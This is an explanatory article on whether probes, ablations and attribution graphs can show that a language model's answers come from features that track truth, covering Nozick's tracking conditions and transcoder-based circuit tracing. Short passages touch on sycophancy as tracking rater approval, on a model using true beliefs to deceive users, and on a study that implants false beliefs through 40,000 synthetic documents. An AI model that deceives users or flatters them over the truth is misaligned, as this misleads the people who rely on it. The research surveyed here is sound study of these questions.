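# Whether interpretability methods show that a model's answers are caused by features that track the truth

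## What it means for an answer to be caused by a feature that tracks the truth

Interpretability research studies which quantities inside a trained neural network correspond to something a person could name, and how those quantities affect the output. One reason to do this is to learn whether a model's answers can be trusted. A language model that answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France has given a true answer, but the answer alone is not enough to tell why the model gave it. Something in the network may have responded to the truth of the claim, or the model may have reproduced a common phrase, followed a hint in the question, or produced the sort of reply that its training rewarded. Researchers can trace an answer back to internal quantities, read a true-or-false signal from them, and alter them to see whether the answer changes. Whether these methods can establish that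 truth was the cause depends first on what that claim means.

### From a prompt to an answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write a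 longer reply, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

The network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, and they change with every prompt. Its weights determine how each layer computes those numbers, and they normally stay fixed after training. Training first adjusts the weights to predict the next token across a large body of text, then usually adjusts them further by rewarding replies that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks.

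### Reading activations and changing them

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a city. To look for one, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations alone. A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true. The common linear version computes the probability that it is true as σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector, w is a learned vector, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The direction of w is the truth direction.

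AUROC, a common score for a probe, is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfectly reversed one. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a probe can score high and still put its cut-off between true and false in the wrong place.

To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Ablation removes a feature or component, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another. For example, an experimenter might copy a vector from a run on "Rome is the capital of France" into a run on "Paris is the capital of France". Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output towards a particular answer, such as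 "false".

### Information, tracking and use

The statement that a truth-tracking feature caused an answer contains three separate claims.

1. Information: the feature's activity differs between true and false statements, so a reading of it improves on guessing.
2. Tracking: the activity follows truth even where truth comes apart from the things that usually accompany it.
3. Use: the model's own computation draws on the feature to produce the answer.

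A feature that responds to words that often appear near each other in text can carry information about truth without tracking it. On a list of statements about capitals, it will be more active for "Paris is the capital of France" than for "Oslo is the capital of France", and a probe built on it may score well. But "Paris is not the capital of France" contains the same words and could activate it just as strongly, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" might well activate it more than "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

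Even a feature that gets the negation and the Australian case right may play no part in producing the model's answers. When someone types "The capital of France is", the model outputs "Paris" before there is a complete statement for a truth feature to respond to. A learned link from "France" and "capital" to "Paris" is enough. The truth feature might become active a token later, at the end of the finished sentence, when the model has already output the answer, so ablating the feature would not change it.

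A feature can also cause an answer without tracking the truth. If the word-pair feature raised the probability of "Paris", then it caused a true answer, but it would have raised the probability of an often-repeated falsehood in the same way.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews work on the idea that networks store properties as directions, separates representation formation, where a property becomes readable from the activations, from representation use, where later computation relies on that property to produce the output. Probing alone cannot establish use. A feature can also carry information about the truth without tracking it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of animal footprints in snow, which carry information about the local wildlife even though the snow doesn't know about the wildlife.

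### What usually goes with truth

A feature that seems to track truth may instead track familiarity, meaning how common the wording, or the pairing of two names, is in the training text. It may also track what people assert, which would almost always agree with the truth except on common misconceptions. Or it could track the expected reply, which depends on the conversation. If the user mistakenly adds "I'm fairly sure it's Lyon", the reply that the user would welcome differs from the true one.

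Recall of a stored association is an odder case, because it is a legitimate way to get the answer right. The network may store a link between France and Paris as a printed multiplication table stores 7 × 8 = 56, with nothing that marks the claim as true. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, examines the suggestion that language models are just enormous look-up tables. A table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so unfamiliar inputs can test this suggestion. Yetman cites Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. When they removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data, 99.98% of the model's moves on a standard test set were still legal, against 99.99% for the best model with full data. That is strong evidence against pure look-up in Othello, but a network can use the rules of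 the game to work out unseen positions, and no rule yields the capital of France. Stored association therefore remains the default explanation for isolated facts.

It is hard to tell whether a probe tracks truth or what people say, because researchers have to train and test it on statements whose truth value is beyond dispute, and those are the statements people agree on. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists some properties that coincide with truth on any usable dataset: being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community. A probe can track any of these instead of truth and score just as well.

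The way language models are trained gives some reason to suspect that a feature that seems to track truth tracks something else. Hofweber and colleagues argue that when a model is trained only to predict text, the training data are the standard of correctness for its internal states. A false but simpler picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text better. On this view, later training that rewards truthful answers can change the standard. But a state can reliably track truth even if its function is something else. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* with a one-layer toy transformer. In its training data, true statements appeared alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones, so a truth signal helped it predict what came next. It memorised individual facts within a few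 steps, but took much longer to learn to separate true from false along a line. Experiments on pretrained language models corroborated the pattern. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a truth signal, because the signal helps to predict text. In a corpus that mixes popular errors with true statements, the most helpful signal might differ slightly from one that tracks truth.

### Nozick's conditions and a network with fixed weights

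Philosophers had an exact account of truth-tracking long before anyone probed a language model. Robert Nozick proposed it in 1981 as a theory of what separates knowing something from guessing correctly. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) sets it out, a person knows a proposition p when four conditions hold:

1. p is in fact true;
2. the person believes p;
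3. had p been false, the person would not have believed it;
4. were p true, the person would believe it.

Condition 3 is now called sensitivity. Becker and Black describe it as a capacity to discriminate, meaning that someone must form the belief in a way that distinguishes the situation where p is true from the one where it is false. Condition 4, adherence, requires the belief to persist through small changes of circumstance that leave p true. This is not redundant, even though p is already true, because it covers nearby situations as well as the actual one. Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, stresses that only close situations count for either condition.

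If "answers" replaces "believes", an experimenter can at least partly test adherence by keeping the fact fixed, varying the wording of the question or the text around it, and checking whether the model still answers "Paris". Sensitivity is harder to test. If France moved its government to Lyon tomorrow, a model whose training ended last month would still answer "Paris" unless someone supplied the news in the prompt or through a search tool. For the model to answer differently without that help, the change would have to come before training. If France had moved its capital in 1950, for example, decades of newspapers and encyclopedias would mention Lyon, and a developer would train a different network on that text.

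That other network would almost certainly answer "Lyon". But it would also answer "Lyon" if the capital had stayed in Paris and everyone had mistakenly written that it was Lyon. The fact affects the network only through the text, so this indirect sensitivity doesn't show whether the network is tracking the truth or what people say.

Nozick's own repair to his theory illustrates the difficulty. He considered a grandmother who sees her grandson running about and correctly believes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed it. Her belief fails sensitivity, yet she plainly knows. Nozick responded by holding the method fixed. If the boy had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have noticed. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, asks what counts as "the method". If it is described too finely,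 as "watching him zip around", it includes the very evidence that ought to vary, and no belief is sensitive under such a description.

Trained networks raise this problem. If the method is running these particular weights, no stored fact can pass, because the weights already contain the evidence. If the method is training on human text and then answering, the model may pass, but the result then applies to a whole family of possible networks, and experiments on the one that exists don't settle it. Barrington also gives thirteen counterexamples to tracking as a theory of knowledge. Most of them matter less here, since the issue is what produced an answer, not whether the model knows anything. But cases where one cause produces a result that a back-up would otherwise have produced do apply directly. Networks also contain back-ups, so an ablation can miss a real cause.

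Experimenters cannot rerun history to change whether a statement is true, so they usually compare different statements instead. For example, they compare activations on "Paris is the capital of France" with activations on "Rome is the capital of France", and do the same for thousands of other pairs. This shows whether a signal differs between true and false statements, but not how activations on the same statement would change if its truth value changed. The two statements in a pair also differ in their words and in how often those words occur together.

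Alternatively, the experimenter can state the fact in the prompt, for instance by telling the model that France's capital has moved to Lyon. This varies the stated fact while keeping the sentence the same. However, it doesn't test knowledge stored in the weights, and a model that answers "Lyon" may just be going along with the user.

A model can treat a false claim differently depending on whether it came from a prompt or from training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F (the real figure is 350 °F). Their methods included persuasive system prompts and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if a claim were true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. With prompting, the model used the false claims in its tasks but often dropped them when challenged, and its internal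 representations remained distinct from those of genuine knowledge. After training on the synthetic documents, the model usually maintained the claims under cross-examination, and linear probes found representations similar to those of genuine knowledge.

This is about as close as anyone has come to testing Nozick's counterfactual, but only the text changed, whereas the counterfactual supposes a change in the world. The internal signal often changed with the text. A feature that tracks what is in the training documents would do that, but so would a truth feature in a network trained on convincing false documents, just as a competent person who reads forged records ends up with false beliefs. Blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, stayed brittle and looked different internally, but these exceptions don't settle the question either. The signal may depend on how well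 a claim fits with everything else the model has learned, or 40,000 documents may be too few to outweigh all the physics in the original training text.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

If we cannot apply Nozick's test, we can ask instead what would make an internal state count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

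Accuracy requires that the values read off the representation are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. The restriction matters. A linguist who is deciphering an unknown language starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead, which would be fairer to a model with misleading training data, and rejected the idea because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth and does less to explain why a model performs well. (A model that had read 40,000 forged pages about cake temperatures would be reasonable and inaccurate.)

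Coherence requires logical consistency, or consistency with the probability axioms if the representation comes in degrees. Rephrasing should make no difference, and the same reading should work for negations and for compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". An accurate probe may be of little use if it isn't coherent. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that truth probes with more than 80% accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences to the data.

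Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the representation work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. The two philosophers acknowledge that this standard is partly for the interpreter's convenience. A model could track truth with a separate signal for each domain, but a researcher would then have no way to read that signal on a topic where the right answer is unknown.

Use requires the model to draw on the representation in the way that beliefs guide action. For example, if a model recommends an umbrella on a rainy day, pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make the advice worse. Use is harder to test for belief than for grammar. Changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should change the next word from "are" to "is", but changing a belief has no fixed effect on the output, because the effect depends on what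 else the model is doing. For instance, a model can use true beliefs to inform its users or to deceive them.

Accuracy corresponds to information, and the two notions of use are nearly the same. None of the four standards corresponds exactly to tracking. Coherence and uniformity test for it indirectly, by requiring that a signal survive negation, rephrasing and a change of topic, which word-pair familiarity should not. But Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a feature for "most Westerners believe this" can be coherent. Such a feature could also be uniform, and a model could certainly use it. It would fail accuracy only where most Westerners are wrong, and datasets of settled facts seldom include such statements. A representation could therefore do well on all four standards and still not track truth in the sense that matters here.

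### Harding's criteria and the dispute over misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) asks more generally when activations represent a property Z of the input, such as part of speech, grammatical number or something more abstract. Harding gives three criteria and a test for each.

An activation h carries information about a property Z when knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. The average reduction is the mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before h is known and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. When a probe predicts Z from h, its expected cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, is at least H(Z | h). An expected loss below H(Z) therefore guarantees that h carries information about Z.

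The use condition holds when removing the information about Z makes the output worse. Experimenters can't directly observe how the later layers read Z, so Harding has them use as stand-ins all the successful probes that could plausibly resemble the way those layers read it. An intervention counts as an ablation of Z only if it makes every one of these probes less certain and leaves the probes for every other property nearly unchanged. Otherwise, an experimenter who means to erase whether a noun is plural may also disrupt the parse of the sentence, and then wrongly attribute the damage to the loss of plurality. Harding grants that real experiments only approximate this standard. The second requirement is especially important for truth, because an ablation that removes familiarity along with truth gives little evidence about which of them the answer depended on.

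Misrepresentation requires that the activations could, at least in principle, represent a property Z incorrectly. Suppose a model rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers can test that explanation by shifting the representation of "waltzes" towards a noun, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the model's judgement improves.

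The requirement that a representation can be mistaken matters because one traditional notion of information rules out error. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that information is factive: a state carries the information that p only if p is true. A representation defined as carrying such information could never be mistaken. Harding's definition avoids this problem because it uses mutual information, which belongs to the whole pattern of activations across many inputs, so the pattern can be informative even when a single activation is wrong.

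Herrmann and Levinstein regard the criterion that a representation must be capable of error as redundant for their purposes, because a representation of truth can already assign a claim the wrong truth value. Yetman objects to Harding's motive for the criterion, which is that representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Yetman denies that either explains anything alone, because success depends on both the map and the procedure for using it. Someone with a perfect map of Toronto who lines up the compass rose backwards will get lost every time, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do fine on the highways. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, when a map of the city ought to help explain trips between any two points.

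Yetman seems to be right about the definition, but the experiment that Harding attaches to the criterion is still worth keeping. When a model answers correctly, a truth signal agrees with a signal for the answer the model is about to give, so only errors can separate the two. If an internal reading is wrong on the same statement as the answer, and correcting the reading corrects the answer, that is much better evidence that the model uses the feature than another hundred correct answers about capital cities. Yetman's complaint about tasks also matters in practice, because a feature that affects the answer when the prompt asks "true or false?" may play no part when the model simply answers a question.

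### Profiles of the checks behind an answer

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (August 2026), Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, to mean patterned support that makes true outputs more likely, and asks which checks supplied that support. Reynolds analyzes the model together with whatever records, tools, sensors or human reviewers are active for the task, rather than the network alone, and calls this combination an arrangement. An arrangement's profile lists the routes by which facts can constrain the output, such as testimony, measurement, retrieval and running code, and records which routes can correct which others.

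The central distinction is between live and inherited checks. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a calibrated assay with logs and standards, or from a text-only model that produces it because such numbers are typical of the genre. The sentence and its truth conditions are the same in both cases. The assay provides a live check because a change in the sample can change the report. The text-only model has at best an inherited check, from people who once checked such things and whose corrections affected the training data. Those corrections must also have been aimed at the facts, since propaganda affects training data too.

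Reynolds requires an arrangement that corrects new errors to meet five conditions along a single connected path. The relevant variation must reach the arrangement, and the arrangement must be able to detect a discrepancy. The check must not merely repeat the error of whatever produced the answer. The discrepancy must be specific enough to guide a response, and the response must arrive in time to improve the output. Sampling a model ten times and taking the majority answer tends to fail the third condition, because ten samples from the same weights can share the same mistake. Training against unit tests or a proof checker can meet all five conditions while the checks are running, but afterwards the model only retains the benefits of that earlier checking.

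Reynolds treats sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as accurate tracking of the wrong target, because raters' approval is a fact about the world and training can make a model very responsive to it.

So far, the proposal consists of predictions and designs for testing them. One prediction is that retrieval should help with questions that records can answer and help much less with questions that need a fresh measurement. The proposal also works at a different level from probes and ablations. A profile can rule out some explanations, since a text-only model's answer cannot depend directly on something that happened after training, but it cannot identify the feature that produced the answer "Paris". Two networks with the same training history and tools could produce that answer in different ways internally, one through a feature that tracks the truth and the other through a stored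 pair of names.

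## How attribution graphs trace an answer to internal features

To find out which internal route led a model to its answer, a researcher has to examine what happens between the prompt and the output. Many of the simpler explanation methods only relate the output to the prompt. Input attribution, for example, scores each word of the prompt by how much it contributed to the output. The researcher can compute this score by deleting the word and measuring how far the probability of the answer falls, or by calculating how sensitive that probability is to a small change in the word's vector.

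A good model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If each word in the prompt is scored by its influence on that answer, "Dallas" and "capital" should both score high. They would do so whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or had memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". The two cases differ in whether anything in the network represented Texas. Scores on the prompt's words can't show this, because "Texas" isn't one of them.

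In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for tracing a model's answer back through its internal features. The researchers developed the method on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt that shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

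### Replacing neurons with features

A transformer's feed-forward layers consist of neurons, each of which computes one number. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use in an explanation. The usual account is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

A transcoder is a second network trained to approximate a feed-forward layer's output from the same input. It has far more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. These units are the features in an attribution graph. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.

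If x_k is the residual stream at layer k, the feature activations there are

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k),

where E_k is a learned encoder matrix and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. The transcoder then reconstructs the feed-forward output y_k from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_k = D_(1→k) a_1 + D_(2→k) a_2 + … + D_(k→k) a_k,

where each D is a learned decoder matrix.

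Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance ‖ŷ_k − y_k‖², summed over layers. The sparsity loss is λ · tanh(c · ‖D_i‖ · a_i), summed over all features i, where ‖D_i‖ is the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors and the researcher chooses λ and c. The tanh function rises quickly from zero and levels off at 1, so the sparsity loss is roughly proportional to the number of active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

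The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

### The replacement model and its local version

Replacing all the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy continuations didn't inflate the figure. The match rate depends heavily on the model and the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% token agreement on its own test prompts for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, while the survey *Understanding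 AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gives about 50% for cross-layer transcoders on general text.

Because a substitute that gives a different answer half the time is a poor guide to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns (how much each position reads from every earlier one) and the denominators it uses to rescale activations, and hold both fixed. At each layer and position, they also add back the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's reconstruction as a constant. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that these error terms are specific to the input, so the corrected model behaves like the original on that input only.

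On its own prompt, the local replacement model reproduces the original model exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the match is exact because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. A useless transcoder would match just as well, with larger error terms, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

### Edges, influence and pruning

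With attention and rescaling fixed, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold, so the effect of one feature on another is a simple multiplication. The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a × w,

where a is the activation of the source and w is the amount that one unit of the source adds to the target. To calculate w, the method follows the source's decoder vectors along the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads, and measures how strongly the result excites the target's encoder. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value that it has before JumpReLU applies the threshold.

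As an example with invented numbers, suppose the graph for the Dallas prompt had three nodes: a "Dallas" feature, a "Texas" feature and the output "Austin". The Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to Texas, so that edge is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Nothing else feeds Texas, so its pre-activation is 3. If that is above the threshold, its activation is also 3. Texas has a weight of 2 to Austin, so that edge is 3 × 2 = 6. Dallas also has a direct weight of 1 to Austin, which adds an edge of 2 × 1 = 2. Austin's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, is the sum of these two edges, 6 + 2 = 8.

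Direct edges understate the importance of Dallas, which does most of its work through Texas. To count indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total input to its target, so that the inputs of each node sum to 1. They call the matrix of these shares A as well. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ gives the three-step paths, and so on. Total influence is

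B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, Texas gets all its input from Dallas (1), while Austin gets 6/8 = 0.75 from Texas and 2/8 = 0.25 from Dallas. The path through Texas carries 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, so the total influence of Dallas on Austin is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, against 0.75 for Texas. Direct edges alone would have made Texas look three times as important as Dallas. Taking absolute values has a cost, though: a feature that pushes hard against the answer also gets a high influence score.

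Attribution graphs can have millions of edges, so the method prunes them. It ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, and researchers group those with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.

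The graph also predicts that ablating the Texas feature in the example should cut Austin's logit from 8 to 2. This follows by arithmetic in the local replacement model, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it holds in the original model.

### Reading the Dallas graph and checking it

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates features labeled "say a capital" because they raise the probability of the names of capitals. Both groups then activate "say Austin" features, which promote the answer. The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

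After settling the feature groups and their labels, the researchers inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

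The swap experiment is more convincing. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found "California" features in the position where "Texas" features had been. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features in the same position, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not produce. Other swaps also worked, though places that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

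*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a philosophical critique, points out that the graph primarily explains the substitute model, which stands in for the real model roughly as a laboratory organism stands in for the species of interest. It accepts that the swap is a partly independent check, because the production model itself answers "Sacramento", and if the substitute misrepresented the computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear.

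Not every successful intervention is worth that much. The experiments hold feed-forward outputs at values computed in advance up to a chosen layer, and they keep attention fixed. Under those conditions a direct edge is almost bound to be confirmed. If the graph has an edge from "Dallas" to "Texas", a drop in "Texas" comes for free, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, and only the knock-on effects on later features and on the answer test anything. They also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the output, which is why they used negative values, and they suspect that the features capture the mechanism only in part. (Such values can also put the model in an off-distribution state, which is a separate problem.)

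If the two-step account is nevertheless right, a representation of Texas helped cause the answer "Austin", which is use in the sense defined earlier. This does not establish tracking of the truth, because a stored link from Texas to Austin could produce the same graph.

### How well the graphs fit

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than unexplained error. Completeness is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of total influence on the output that travels from the prompt's tokens through features alone.

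The two scores would differ if an error node supplied a quarter of the input to Texas in the three-node example. With Dallas as the start of the graph, the paths from Dallas to Austin would carry 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.81, which is the replacement score. The completeness score would be 0.89, because it gives partial credit for a node whose inputs are mostly explained.

Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for an example graph from the research model. The graph is for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone". The replacement score means that nearly two-fifths of the influence on that answer began in error terms. Transcoders that work on one layer at a time scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) later reported higher scores on two other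 small models using *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, with about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, several groups have re-implemented the method on open models and reproduced many of the original findings.

Both scores describe the graph itself and don't show that the original model works in the same way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on downstream features. The influence the graph assigned to each pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. That is fairly good, although some of the agreement must come from direct edges that the set-up almost guarantees.

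They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Errors in the size of the effects grew faster than errors in their direction, and larger transcoders matched the sizes less well. A graph is therefore most reliable for identifying which features matter a few layers later, and much less reliable for measuring how much an early feature matters to the final answer.

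All these measurements come from the small research model. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues report only that graphs gave them satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The published diagrams are also simpler than the full graphs. For one prompt about an acronym, the default pruning left 55 nodes and reduced completeness to 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. Researchers then draw a handful of boxes from the remaining nodes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these boxes because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts of the computation.

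### What the graph leaves out

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can't show what caused it. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. Similarly, if a model checked whether a claim was true in a part of the computation that the transcoder had failed to learn, the graph would show the answer but not the check.

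A graph also contains only active features, but a model may give an answer because some feature was inactive. For example, a model seems to answer questions about famous people because a feature that would have triggered a refusal is suppressed. A "this is false" feature could work the same way, affecting true answers only by being inactive. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph, but they have to know which of tens of millions to look for. They usually find them by comparing two prompts, one of which activates them.

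The most serious omission may be that the graphs treat attention as fixed and don't explain it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For many prompts, including multiple-choice questions, the whole computation is in selecting where to attend, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs are essentially useless in those cases.

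### Attributing attention

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap. An attention head computes a score, x_q · W x_k, that determines how much position q reads from position k. Here x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions, and W is a matrix of learned weights. If each residual stream is a sum of features plus a remainder, the score expands into a sum of terms, each pairing a feature at q with a feature at k. Listing the largest terms explains why the head attended where it did. The method also records how much each head contributed to each edge.

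In the Sally example, one set of heads had already marked "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads took over when the important ones stopped attending.

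In a second case, which comes closer to tracking truth, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question has "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and others did so when they clashed. They had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas first and then compare, but found no clear evidence of that. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". This looks like a check on the claim, and the model used it. But the heads respond to a fit between "yellow" and "banana", and a stored association between the two words would produce that fit whether or not the association was true.

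To track individual heads, Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders, which imitate the computation between layers, to sparse autoencoders, which break up the activations at each layer. As a result, steps through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, and the edges may apply only to one prompt. The method also doesn't yet automatically identify why a head didn't attend to other positions. Error nodes remained a problem too, and in the multiple-choice case they hid part of what activates the "correct answer" features.

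Other work tries to make attention simpler to explain. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which heads compare positions into a few readable components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. On ten graphs, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the ordinary one to account for 90% of the attribution. The explanation then applies to the retrained model, so it suits a developer who plans to deploy that model but is less useful for auditing the original. The standard tools do not yet include these methods, and CLT-Forge still holds attention fixed.

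### Whether the features belong to the model

A transcoder can match a layer's output without computing it in the same way, and training pushes cross-layer transcoders somewhat toward computing it differently. Each of their features can write to every later layer, so one feature can replace a whole chain of features. On a prompt that matches Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart, single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. Merging them made the graph easier to read, but it also hid a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other, which may well be part of how the model works.

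*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested cross-layer transcoders on a toy model that computes logical functions by a known route. The transcoders could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour, and common sparsity penalties encouraged them to do so. In preliminary comparisons on real language models, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

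The bias towards flattening chains is unlikely to have created the step through Texas in the Dallas graph, and the swap also supports that step. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because it could be a real shortcut in Haiku or a longer route that the transcoder flattened. We would have to tell these apart to know whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or recalled it.

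Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, raise a more basic doubt about the features themselves. They examined 13 open single-layer transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many features were near-copies of individual neurons. In most of the models, these copies accounted for over half of all feature activity in late layers. Few of the remaining features reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In their largest transcoder, only about 22,000 of a million features reappeared, roughly the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activity count separately.

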